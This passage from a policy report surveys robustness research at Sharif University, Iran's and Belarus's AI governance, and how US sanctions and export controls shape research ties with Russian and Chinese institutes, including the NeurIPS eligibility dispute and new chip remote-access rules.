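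The evidence of national bias justifies testing for it, but not treating one government's position as the right answer, because a model that swaps an American bias for a Russian one is no less biased. The method in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* would suit the stated problem better. An examiner could present rival national accounts, switch their labels and mark the model down for favouring any country, including Russia. Russian researchers have already built such a test, and ISP RAS could add it to the check before March.

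## Robustness and safety research in Iran and Belarus

There is much less public information about AI safety work in Iran and Belarus, both under Western sanctions, than in Russia or China. In Iran, the clearest examples are papers by university researchers on getting image-recognition systems to detect inputs unlike their training data. In Belarus, a state informatics institute wrote a model AI law for a group of former Soviet republics.

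### Unfamiliar inputs at Sharif University

Sharif University of Technology in Tehran is a civilian university under Iran's science ministry, and it attracts many of the top scorers in the national entrance exam. Mohammad Hossein Rohban's group there works on detecting outliers, which are inputs unlike those a model was trained on. For instance, a system trained on scans of healthy brains should flag a tumour as unfamiliar. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) describes how an attacker can use the same tiny changes that fool a classifier to make an outlier look normal, or a normal image look like an outlier.

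The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter training examples to fool the model and teach it to answer correctly anyway. This is hard to do for outlier detection because developers don't have the outliers in advance. Researchers therefore train on stand-ins, often a fixed collection of unrelated pictures. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) argue that stand-ins should be varied and close to the normal images, but still recognisably different.

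Their case for closeness starts from a simple model. Normal inputs form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Real outliers form the same curve around a, and the stand-ins form it around a′. The best detector trained on the stand-ins puts its boundary halfway, at a′/2. If an attacker can move any input by ε, and all three curves lie along one line, the error rates are:

- for normal inputs, 1 − Φ(a′/2 − ε)
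- for real outliers, 1 − Φ(a − a′/2 − ε)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the real outliers are at a = 4 and ε is 0.5. With the stand-ins also at 4, the detector misclassifies about 7 per cent of normal inputs and about 7 per cent of outliers. With the stand-ins at 8, it gets almost every normal input right but misses 69 per cent of the real outliers, because the boundary has moved out to where they are. With the stand-ins at 2, too close to the normal inputs, it wrongly flags 31 per cent of normal inputs.

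Variety matters for a similar reason. If all the stand-ins lie in one direction, the detector learns nothing about outliers on the other side.

RODEO generates stand-ins to fit this description. For a detector that checks screws, it works as follows:

1. A language tool finds words close to "screw", such as "nail", and the researchers add descriptions of faults, such as "broken screw". They drop any word that is too close in meaning.
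2. They partly cover a real photograph of a screw with random noise. An image generator removes the noise while CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, steers the result towards "nail" or "broken screw".
3. They discard any picture that CLIP still matches too well with "screw".
4. They train the detector on attacked versions of both the real photographs and the generated ones.

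Mirzaei and colleagues tested the detector on 11 image collections, including brain scans and photographs of industrial parts. Their measure is the chance that the detector gives a random outlier a higher anomaly score than a random normal image, so guessing scores 50 per cent. RODEO averaged 83.7 per cent on unaltered images and 63.5 per cent under attack. The best earlier method in that comparison scored 31.7 per cent under attack. The method that did best on unaltered images fell from 90.1 per cent to 3.7 per cent under attack.

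The comparison somewhat overstates RODEO's advantage because it leaves out ATD, the method from the group's own 2022 paper. In another test, which used a standard set of small photographs called CIFAR-10 as the normal images, RODEO scored 69.5 per cent under attack and ATD scored 69.1. With the related set CIFAR-100, RODEO scored 64.7 and ATD 54.8. An experiment in which the researchers changed only the stand-ins provides better evidence for the central idea. Across six collections, the score under attack was 36.5 per cent with pictures from the public ImageNet dataset and 65.6 per cent with RODEO's generated pictures.

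Even so, a detector that scores 63.5 per cent under attack ranks more than a third of pairs wrongly. On the industrial parts, RODEO scored only 14.9 per cent under attack. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses the same collection as a main test for a newer method, COBRA.

The subject overlaps with the Russian programme. ISP RAS planned to have its own test for unfamiliar inputs in 2026, four years after the Sharif group published on how such tests fail. But there is no sign that the Iranian state asked for this work. Mirzaei and colleagues call robustness an "important machine learning safety feature", and in their acknowledgements they thank individual researchers but name no ministry or grant. Nine of the ten authors were at Sharif and one was at Isfahan University of Technology, though Mirzaei's contact address was already at EPFL, a Swiss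 university.

The group also has connections abroad. Rohban and Mirzaei wrote a 2021 survey with Dan Hendrycks, a prominent American AI safety researcher, which is cited in *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025), a related paper on robust detection. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), whose funders include a British training centre for "safe and trusted" AI, cites the 2022 Sharif paper.

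### Iran's AI strategy

In June 2024 Iran's Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which oversees cultural and educational policy, approved a National AI Document. The council addressed it to most of the government, including the defence and intelligence ministries, the General Staff of the Armed Forces and the body that runs the country's seminaries.

The targets of Iran's AI roadmap are economic. According to Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, they include $8 billion of investment, a 12 per cent share of GDP for AI and the use of AI in 45 per cent of industry. Iran would need to train 600,000 experts by the Persian year that begins in March 2031. These targets don't show whether the roadmap's 155 projects and activities include any safety research.

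It is also unclear who would run a safety programme in Iran, or which body a foreign AI safety institute would deal with. President Ebrahim Raisi ordered a national AI centre in December 2023. The following July, after Raisi's death, the caretaker president inaugurated the National AI Organization. Iran Daily's *Iran launches National AI Organization* describes its focus as infrastructure, data and work with private companies. Eghtesad Online's *Iran to launch national artificial intelligence organization* (2025) reported that parliament voted in October 2025 for an independent organisation of the same name under the president's supervision. Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science and technology, says in CISTC's *Vice President* that his office is the main authority for AI strategy.

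Filter.Watch's *Control Over Innovation* (2025), an investigation into Iranian AI policy, describes the official aims as national development and security, and raises concerns about AI as a tool of surveillance. Persian has separate words for security (*amniyat*) and safety (*imeni*), so Iranian official texts should distinguish the two more clearly than Russian or Chinese ones. A promise of *amniyat* shouldn't be counted as a promise to study how AI systems fail.

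### Iranian science under sanctions

Iran has faced American sanctions on and off since the 1979 hostage crisis, so its experience may suggest what prolonged sanctions do to research. The available studies cover either science as a whole or medicine, and none covers AI separately.

Iran's yearly output of papers in the Scopus database rose from 877 in 1996 to 76,939 in 2024, according to *Iran's great scientific divergence* (Roohi, 2026). Citation impact, adjusted for field and year so that the world average is 1, rose from 0.53 to 1.12. Roohi contrasts the 88-fold rise in volume with the twofold rise in impact and concludes that the system's influence has not kept pace with its growth. The contrast is partly a result of the measures used, since no country's average impact could rise 88-fold from 0.53. Comparing Iran's impact with that of other countries is more useful. The Netherlands and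 Singapore stayed above 1.5, while South Korea and Taiwan were generally at 1.1 to 1.2, which Iran had reached by 2024.

Roohi doesn't separate the effect of sanctions from the many domestic causes. Iran closed its universities from 1980 to 1983 to "Islamise" them, and teaching staff fell from 16,877 to 9,042. Later, universities often rewarded academics for the number of papers they published.

In *Impact of United States political sanctions on international collaborations and research*, Kokabisaghi, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested whether hardship drives Iranian scientists to look for foreign partners. The rate of international collaboration fell when sanctions eased between 1996 and 2004 and rose between 2010 and 2015, which fits that hypothesis. But its correlation with Iran's GDP was only 0.183 (p = 0.417), too weak to distinguish from chance. The review *Evolution of Iran's health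 research system over the past 50 years* reports that from 2005 to 2014 collaboration grew about as fast in Iran as in Egypt and Israel, and faster than in Turkey.

The United States is still Iran's main research partner. Hoover Institution's *Iran's S&T Ecosystem* (2025), a guide for American research security officers, searched the Web of Science database for papers with authors in both countries and found 2,051 from 2015 and 5,153 from 2024. This is an increase of about 150 per cent, although the guide gives it as more than 250 per cent. China rose from fifth place to second after 2019, while Russia never ranked above 19th, so shared hostility to sanctions has not made Russians and Iranians close scientific partners. Most of the leading Iranian–American topics were in medicine, energy and materials, but 98 papers since 2015 were on "deep visual recognition", which is RODEO's field.

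Emigration probably explains much of this. *50 years of Iranian clinical, biomedical, and public health research* notes that the United States, Britain and Canada, Iran's main partners in health research, are also among the most common destinations for Iranian students and emigrants. Researchers who emigrate keep writing papers with colleagues in Iran, and those who return still collaborate with their former supervisors abroad.

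Individual researchers describe much more obstruction than the totals suggest. Zarghami (2013), in *Illogical and Unethical Scientific Sanctions Against Iranian Authors*, quotes an American psychiatry journal that refused a manuscript because its authors were "from an Iranian government-supported institution". In the interview study *Control of antimicrobial resistance in Iran*, a manager at the Iranian Mycological Society said many journals reject papers as soon as they see the affiliation. Kokabisaghi and colleagues add that scientists can't pay publication and conference fees because currency exchange is blocked, and that some software and online resources block Iranian internet addresses. US rules exempt much ordinary publishing, but anxious editors or companies may still refuse. Jafarbeklou, in *The Right to Science Under Siege*, argues that such over-compliance has cut Iranian academics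 off from digital services since UN sanctions returned in late 2025, despite an American licence.

*Economic sanctions and academia* (Bezuidenhout, Karrar and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 328 academics in Sudan, which was then emerging from 20 years of American sanctions. Asked for the three main difficulties in managing a research grant, respondents most often named banking restrictions (65 per cent), followed by paying for core purchases such as hardware and software (46 per cent). Nearly 99 per cent said that sanctions had affected their work. The respondents volunteered, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but the banking problem matches what the Iranians describe.

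The two kinds of evidence are compatible because databases record only published papers, not those that journals refused or that researchers could not afford to finish. Sanctions have clearly not stopped Iranian science or isolated it from the United States, but they may have made it slower and less visible, to an extent that none of these studies can measure.

The effect of sanctions on AI research probably depends on the subject. RODEO used an image generator, a version of CLIP and an image dataset that others had already released, so the researchers didn't need to buy access to a commercial model. To test a closed frontier model for deception, a researcher in Tehran would need an account, a means of payment and an IP address that the provider accepts. Sanctions may therefore steer Iranian researchers towards robustness work on small, open models.

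### War damage to the universities

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and on 6 April an airstrike hit Sharif's computing centre. The university's president, Massoud Tajrishy, wrote in an open letter that the attack had destroyed servers and research data accumulated over decades (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). An economics professor told the Associated Press that all the university's web services were down, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran's Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026). *Researchers express 'grave concern' over attacks on Iranian institutions and science* (Banks, 2026) reports that attacks also damaged the information and communication technology institute at Isfahan University of Technology, the other university behind RODEO, within the same few weeks.

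The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that Israel had said it would attack what it considered military infrastructure inside universities, and that the Sharif data centre supported Iran's AI platform. The professor called Sharif purely academic. Times Higher Education's *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets* describes a dangerous blurring of civilian and military work there. The Hoover guide mentions two Sharif computing professors whom the US Treasury put on its SDN List in 2012, one over human rights abuses and the other over nuclear procurement. Neither case involves the outlier-detection group, but colleagues in the same field can share a campus, a network and a data centre.

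In June, Tajrishy put Sharif's losses at about $48.8 million, according to Azattyk's *Ирандагы Шариф университети согуштан 48 млн долларга зыян тартканын билдирди*. *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026), published by Press TV, from Iran's state broadcaster, cites a science ministry official who counted 44 damaged scientific and higher education centres across the country and about $1.9 billion in losses. No one has published a figure for how much AI research the country lost. RODEO's code is on GitHub, an American website, so the bombing couldn't damage it.

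By late November Sharif was opening new facilities again. Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026) presents the latest one as a way to reduce energy waste and bring universities closer to industry. Sharif has Iran's best-documented robustness research, but the centre's stated purpose does not include safety.

### Belarus and the model AI law

The United Institute of Informatics Problems (UIIP) is part of the National Academy of Sciences of Belarus. Its main known contribution to AI governance is a model law for the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics. The CIS Interparliamentary Assembly, made up of members of these countries' parliaments, writes model laws, which no country has to adopt.

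The institute won a competition to draft the law in May 2023. Its director, Sergei Kruglikov, later said the competition had opened that month. *Belarus suggests model law on artificial intelligence to CIS states* (2023), from the Belarusian state news agency BelTA, reports that the institute had presented a text to the assembly's expert council by 26 May. This schedule left little time for rival drafts.

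Revision took much longer. The assembly's science and education commission adopted the concept of the law in October 2023 and approved the draft in March 2025, with parliamentarians from eight countries taking part. Russian senator Liliya Gumerova chaired both meetings. The full assembly adopted the law on 18 April 2025.

According to *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (IPA CIS, 2025), the assembly's report on the March meeting, the model law is meant to set common terms and principles for using AI. Common terms could clarify, for instance, which sense of *bezopasnost* a law uses. In *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies*, written before the model law was adopted, Tereschenko and Tokolov (2025) expected it to prepare the ground for comprehensive national laws. But Russia, the largest member, passed its own narrower law in 2026.

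The model law may have more influence within Belarus. Belarus.by, the country's official website, quotes Kruglikov on plans for a national AI bill whose glossary draws on the model law. A working group of 42 specialists from different ministries is drafting the bill. The ministries have also endorsed the Academy of Sciences as the regulator for AI. The Academy would enforce rules based on definitions that its own institute wrote, and would presumably have to apply those rules to the institute's AI projects. Belarus has few other sources of this expertise, but an outside reviewer would make the arrangement more credible.

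UIIP NAS of Belarus' *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly* (2025) describes a step towards a unified legal approach and mentions no benchmark, testing tool or experiment. The institute's engineers may well study how AI systems fail, as their colleagues in Moscow do, but a legal text is weak evidence about technical research. Foreign researchers looking for a technical partner in Minsk would need to start with its scientific papers.

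## What sanctions and export rules forbid researchers to do

American law lets a US researcher read a paper by ISP RAS in Moscow but may forbid them to help improve it, because the institute is on the Treasury's SDN List, which cuts off nearly all dealings. The researcher could usually do both with a paper from BAAI in Beijing, which is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. That list restricts only what people may send to BAAI.

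### The SDN List

When the Treasury lists an organisation, it freezes any of the organisation's property that is in the United States or held by US persons. US persons may no longer provide funds, goods or services to the organisation, or receive any from it, unless the Treasury grants a licence or an exemption applies. The same rules apply to any company that is at least half owned by listed persons. The ban on services is troublesome for researchers because it can cover reviewing, teaching or debugging, even when the work is unpaid.

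"US persons" means US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, American organisations, and anyone in the United States. A German professor in Germany is outside that definition but is still forbidden to cause a US person to break the rules, for instance by sending a payment through an American bank. The SDN entry for ISP RAS, which appears in Lursoft's *Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences* (2024), also includes a warning about secondary sanctions, which are penalties for foreigners. Foreign banks risk these if they handle significant transactions involving Russia's military-industrial base. A German bank might therefore refuse a transfer to ISP RAS that German law allows.

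The U.S. Department of the Treasury explained why it listed the Russian institutes in two 2024 announcements, *As Russia Feels Effects of Multilateral Sanctions Campaign, Treasury Takes Further Action* (August) and *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (October). The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reason for listing BAAI in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

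| Institute | List and date | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Informatics and Management" research centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences | SDN List, 23 August 2024 | A researcher developed a way to model financial flows for the military-industrial base |
| AIRI | SDN List, 23 August 2024 | It developed neural networks related to unmanned vehicles |
| Russian Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (RAIRI) | SDN List, 23 August 2024 | A leading researcher gave a presentation on robotic systems at a military forum |
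| ISP RAS | SDN List, 30 October 2024 | Its clients include Security Code, a company under sanctions that serves the defence and interior ministries |
| BAAI | Entity List, 25 March 2025 | It acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation |

The "Informatics and Management" centre usually calls itself "Computer Science and Control" in English. Lursoft's *Federal State Institution Federal Research Center Informatics and Management* (2024) includes that name among several aliases, and anyone who searches for only one of them could miss the listing.

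The formal ground for all four Russian listings is broader than the reasons in the table. Executive Order 14024 allows the Treasury to list anyone who operates in the technology sector of the Russian economy, so it didn't have to show that ISP RAS worked for the armed forces. The Treasury's explanation links the institute to the military rather indirectly, through a client's customers and an unnamed body that has helped with cyber intelligence. It mentions neither trusted AI nor the hardened PyTorch, so ISP RAS's own catalogue gives stronger grounds for the listing than the Treasury's explanation does.

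AIRI's listing may matter more for language-model research. Its staff helped build the test for national bias in models, and an American who wanted to extend that test with them would face the same rules as with ISP RAS.

### The Entity List

A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and where appropriate the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an entity is acting against American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Adding an entity takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep an institute on the list even if all the others vote to remove it.

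The US Commerce Department announced on 25 March 2025 that it was adding 80 organisations, including BAAI, to its Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities*, 2025). Exporters now need a licence to send BAAI any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use items. The department refuses licence applications by default. The requirement also covers some foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

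The Entity List doesn't freeze money or forbid services in general. An American can still pay a BAAI researcher's airfare, use a BAAI model or speak at BAAI's yearly conference, as long as the talk contains no unpublished controlled technology.

BAAI called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis" and described itself as a private non-profit institution, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). It also pointed out that its research is publicly accessible and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, 2025). None of this disproves the charge that BAAI did defence work, because an institute can publish its models and also supply the military. The only reason given in the official notice is that BAAI and a second organisation, Beijing Innovation Wisdom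 Technology, developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". The notice names no model, contract or customer, so outsiders can't check the charge.

### ISP RAS in Europe, Britain and Ukraine

Most of America's allies have not followed it in listing ISP RAS. In February 2026 OpenSanctions, a database that combines official lists from many countries, showed the institute on American lists and a Taiwanese export-control list, but showed no entry from the EU, Britain or Ukraine. Ukrainian military intelligence has a page on the institute in its public War & Sanctions database, titled *Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences*, but a page there is not itself a legal ban.

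Annex IV to the EU's main decision on economic sanctions against Russia lists bodies that support the Russian military-industrial complex. Exporters face tighter limits on sending these bodies dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The annex doesn't freeze their assets, so a search of asset-freeze lists can miss them. The Council of the European Union added 53 names in February 2025 through *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/394*. A European laboratory should check the annex before sending equipment to any Russian institute. Even an unlisted institute can't lawfully receive most advanced computing hardware, because the EU restricts such exports to all of Russia.

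Co-authors can be subject to different rules. A British academic with no American funding or nationality could probably write a paper with ISP RAS without breaking sanctions law, but an American co-author might need a licence.

### Exemptions for publications and research

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, on which most US sanctions rest, does not let the president regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", including published material. This holds for any format and whether or not the exchange is commercial. The Act also exempts ordinary travel expenses and personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

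In its sanctions regulations, the Treasury limits the exemption for information to material that is "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and excludes substantive changes or improvements to that material. A finished paper is therefore exempt, but a draft that an American helps to rewrite may not be.

Commerce's export rules contain two exclusions of their own:

- **Published information.** Technology and software are outside the rules once anyone can obtain them without restriction, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. This also covers manuscripts that an author sends to co-authors, editors or reviewers with the intention of publishing them.
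- **Fundamental research.** This means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. Technology and software that come out of it are outside the rules if the researchers intend to publish them.

A university group loses the fundamental-research exclusion if it lets a sponsor hold back its findings. The trusted AI consortium's regional pilots would not qualify, because the regions sign non-disclosure agreements. The exclusion covers what researchers learn and write but not their equipment, so a graphics processor would not qualify, whatever experiment it was for.

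Neither exclusion overrides the SDN List. Publishing everything from a project with ISP RAS would satisfy Commerce but not the Treasury, which looks at whether an American has provided a service to a listed body. Someone used to working with Chinese universities might miss this and assume that publication makes the project lawful.

### One robustness paper, from reading to joint testing

Suppose a group at ISP RAS has found a better way to defend a video classifier against printed patches, and a researcher at an American university wants to help. The table shows what the researcher may do without a licence, and how that would change if the group were at BAAI.

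| Step | ISP RAS (SDN List) | BAAI (Entity List) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and citing the published paper | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reviewing it for a conference | Disputed, and barred by some organisers | Allowed |
| Co-authoring the next version | Barred without a licence, on the cautious view | Allowed if the authors intend open publication |
| Paying for an author's travel | Barred without a licence | Allowed |
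| Sending unpublished code | Barred without a licence | Allowed for fundamental research meant for publication, otherwise needs a licence |
| Running a joint test | Barred without a licence | Depends on the software and equipment each side supplies |

Lawyers disagree most about reviewing papers. In 2003 the Treasury told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large publisher of technical papers, that editing manuscripts from Iran could be a prohibited service. In April 2004 it ruled instead that the IEEE's peer review and ordinary editing were exempt. After publishers sued, the Treasury issued general licences, which allow a type of transaction without individual applications, for publishing with authors in Cuba, Iran and Sudan.

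A lawyer for a cautious conference would answer that those decisions concerned embargoes on countries, whereas ISP RAS is a blocked organisation. Reviewers also suggest changes. If an American reviewer asks the Moscow group to test its defence against an attacker who knows how it works, and the group does so, that advice substantially improves the paper.

A lawyer on the other side would cite the words "directly or indirectly" and argue that the Treasury indirectly restricts finished papers if it forbids the review they must pass before publication. In 2020 two federal judges blocked parts of a planned American ban on TikTok because they found that it indirectly restricted informational materials. Their rulings support a broad reading, although TikTok's users were posting finished videos and nobody was editing them for a blocked organisation.

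Co-authorship is riskier than reviewing because the American would help create the work. An informal email suggesting a larger training set might pass as personal communication, but months of shared experiments would look much more like a service. It's also unclear what happens if the Russian author works on the paper at home and leaves the institute's name off it. The Treasury listed ISP RAS, not its employees, so some dealings with them as private individuals remain lawful. But a false or missing affiliation would make the arrangement look like evasion.

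Whether travel is allowed without a licence depends on who pays and for what. The American may buy a ticket to Moscow under the travel exemption, but teaching a course at the institute would be a service. Paying for an ISP RAS author to present the paper in Boston would benefit the institute, so it needs a licence.

An American researcher may not email an unpublished program to ISP RAS, and since March 2024 the Commerce Department has also required a licence for exports to anyone listed under Executive Order 14024. But if the researcher posts the same program on a public website, the institute can download it like anyone else. The researcher still can't help the institute install the program or adapt it to its data.

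A joint test would combine most of these steps, since the teams would exchange unpublished results and fix each other's programs. A test with ISP RAS would need a specific licence, which the Treasury grants for a named transaction. An American team and a BAAI team could run a public benchmark on public models and compare scores without a licence. They would probably need one if the American team supplied controlled chips or the unpublished weights of a commercial model.

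### Russian developers and the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Its maintainers review proposed changes to parts of the code and pass on the good ones. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, removed about a dozen Russians from the list of maintainers, citing "various compliance requirements". They could return if they provided sufficient documentation. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the change.

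The first explanation was too vague for anyone to know what they had done wrong. Another maintainer, James Bottomley, later passed on the legal advice that people could not be maintainers if their employer was on the SDN List or controlled by a listed company.

The removals came more than a week before the Treasury listed ISP RAS, so the institute did not cause them, but the same advice soon applied to it. Its Linux security centre says the kernel's developers have accepted roughly 300 of its fixes. Each one removed a fault from code that American hospitals, American banks and the Russian state all run.

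The removals didn't delete any code or forbid Russians from proposing changes. Guidance from the Linux Foundation in January 2025 warned developers mainly about two-way collaboration with listed organisations, and treated an unsolicited fix as less of a problem. That distinction suits the law better than it suits kernel development, where developers seldom accept a complicated fix as submitted and usually ask for changes over several rounds. If a maintainer is afraid to reply, an ISP RAS engineer with a nearly correct fix may never learn what was wrong with it.

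Someone who finds faults in Linux can also exploit them or pass them to an intelligence service, which is a reason to examine code from ISP RAS carefully, perhaps more carefully than most. But the fixes shouldn't be discouraged on these grounds, since an unreported fault is more useful to an attacker than a reported one.

### The NeurIPS dispute

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where some ISP RAS work has appeared, is run by an American foundation. In mid-March 2026 the conference announced in its author handbook that it could not provide "peer review, editing, and publishing" to organisations under US sanctions, and linked to a government database. According to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, the database also covered the Entity List. Taken literally, the rule would have shut out BAAI along with hundreds of other Chinese organisations.

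Some senior Chinese researchers resigned from their conference roles, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed (Caixin Global, *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants*, 2026). On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential state-backed body, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026). CAST also stopped accepting applications for funding to attend. Baptista reported for Reuters that it would spend the money on domestic conferences, or on foreign ones that respected Chinese academics.

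The organisers backed down almost at once. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and said that, because of a misunderstanding with its lawyers, it had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than it was required to follow. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* attributes the confusion to uncertainty over how far the policy would restrict publishing, editing and reviewing.

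The revised rule in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* accepts papers from institutions that are not on the SDN List, so BAAI may submit. It still excludes SDNs and anyone the organisers reasonably believe to be "affiliated with" one. It also mistakenly places the office that runs the list in the State Department instead of the Treasury. The error has no legal effect, but it may worry researchers who depend on an organisation's reading of sanctions law.

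The narrower SDN List targets drug traffickers and terrorist groups, as The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) says, but it also includes ISP RAS, AIRI and the "Informatics and Management" centre. Chinese researchers had enough influence at the conference to get the mistake corrected. Russian institutes on the list are still excluded, and few people protested on their behalf.

The word "affiliated" widens the effect. If nine of a paper's ten authors work at unlisted universities and the tenth works at AIRI, NeurIPS would have to refuse the paper or ask the tenth author to withdraw. Russian researchers often have two employers, so a listing can affect colleagues who have no connection with what the Treasury objected to.

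Although the organisers apologised and corrected their mistake within days, the Chinese reaction continued. The Wire China reports that CAST will not count papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 when it assesses scientists. The episode has also strengthened calls for a research system independent of America and given Chinese scientists a lasting reason to publish elsewhere. The break is still far from complete, as the organising committee for the conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, includes a researcher from Peking University.

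### Access to chips

Safety researchers also need computing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. A new rule restricted such rentals on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing limits through data centres in third countries.

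According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in countries under an American arms embargo. These countries include China, Russia, Belarus and Iran. A subsidiary elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of them.

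"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. To get a chip's figure, engineers multiply the trillions of operations it can perform per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 manages 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The threshold is therefore about 2,400 A100s, or about 760 H100s, which score nearly 16,000 each. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran most of the open models in its July 2025 risk report on eight A100s, with a combined score of about 40,000. A data centre could support 300 such projects at once before it reached the limit. The rule targets training and running large models, and researchers can test a model that someone else has trained while staying far below the limit.

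Researchers may have less room in practice than this suggests. The threshold applies to the total a data centre provides to all such customers, and it counts facilities that share work over a network together. A small safety project could therefore lose access because a large company rents from the same provider. A provider might also find it simpler to refuse all Chinese customers than to keep count. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and commenters could ask for an explicit exception for safety testing.

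The same rule rescinds a January 2025 control on the weights of some advanced AI models, which the government had said it would not enforce. This makes little difference to BAAI, since its listing covers unpublished weights and everything else subject to the export rules.

Russia has less access than China, because American and European controls since 2022 cover the whole country. The Russian business magazine Profile listed a shortage of graphics processors and a lag of six to eight months among the topics of its report on remarks that Shadaev, the digital minister, made in November 2026. The lag is surprisingly short if it is measured against the world's best models. Open foreign models may be much of the reason, because a Russian developer who starts from one avoids the most expensive part of training.

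The shortage probably affects some kinds of safety research much more than others. A group can attack an image classifier with one good graphics card, so the tests on ISP RAS's platform need little hardware. Studying how deception develops while a large model is in training takes far more hardware. The Russian preference for classifier security began before 2022, so chip controls didn't create it, but they make it harder for Russian researchers to move on to other problems.

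### Whether to restrict safety research

Supporters of restriction can point out that robustness research has military uses. The methods that help a driverless car recognise a pedestrian in a patterned T-shirt could help a drone recognise a camouflaged vehicle. The Treasury cited AIRI's work on unmanned vehicles, and the Russian armed forces may receive software from the trusted AI centre. An institute whose funding and standards come from the state also can't promise a foreign partner that joint work will stay civilian.

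These are good reasons to withhold money, chips and engineering help, but weaker reasons to obstruct review and publication, because Russian military engineers can already read nearly everything that American robustness researchers publish. Excluding ISP RAS from a conference does little to slow those engineers down, and it makes it harder for foreign scientists to find errors in the institute's work and to learn what it is doing.

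The argument for openness is strongest when both sides benefit, as with a bug report on PyTorch. If engineers at ISP RAS can't discuss a flaw privately with PyTorch's American developers, they can publish it immediately, which exposes users before a fix exists, or tell only the Russian authorities. Either would be worse for American security than a private discussion.

Openness is less useful when the findings help one side more than the other. A method for bypassing a particular company's safeguards helps the people who maintain them, but also anyone who wants to misuse the model. Such work can be harmful even if it is called "safety research", so a licence officer would have to look at the project itself.

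The rules also discourage work that they permit, because it is often rational for an organisation to over-comply. The Treasury can impose a civil penalty of more than $350,000 for a single violation, even if the offender didn't know it was breaking the law. If a conference thought that reviewing a paper carried a one in a thousand chance of such a penalty, the expected cost would be about $350 before legal fees. The conference gains almost nothing from one more paper among thousands, so refusing is cheaper even when the review is probably lawful.

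NeurIPS's apology is unusually direct evidence of this, because the organisers admitted they had published a rule stricter than the law required. Similarly, in 2019 IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, then let them back within days once the department clarified the rules. Both reversals followed protests by Chinese scientists, whose papers and reviews these organisations need. The American psychiatry journal that turned away Iranian authors faced much less pressure. Errors that affect smaller or less popular research communities probably last longer.

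These cases show that over-compliance happens, but not how much safety research it has prevented. Nobody has counted the reviews that editors declined to arrange or the fixes that maintainers left unanswered. Even a fall in joint papers could have other causes, including the war in Ukraine and universities' own boycotts of Russian institutions.

The Treasury could remove much of the uncertainty with a general licence for peer review, ordinary editing and reports of software flaws, modelled on the publishing licences it wrote in 2004, while keeping the bans on payments, equipment and joint engineering. The licence would give ISP RAS some prestige and free advice, which is a real drawback while Russia is at war. But foreign reviewers would see the institute's work before publication and could question its authors, which is one of the few ways to learn what Russia means by a "trusted" system.

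## How much research crosses the borders, and in which language

Russian scientists are writing fewer papers with Western colleagues than they did before 2022, as one would expect if sanctions and cautious lawyers were keeping them apart. But they are also writing fewer papers of every other kind. The war, emigration and Russia's own science policy all affected research while the sanctions were tightening, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline each caused.

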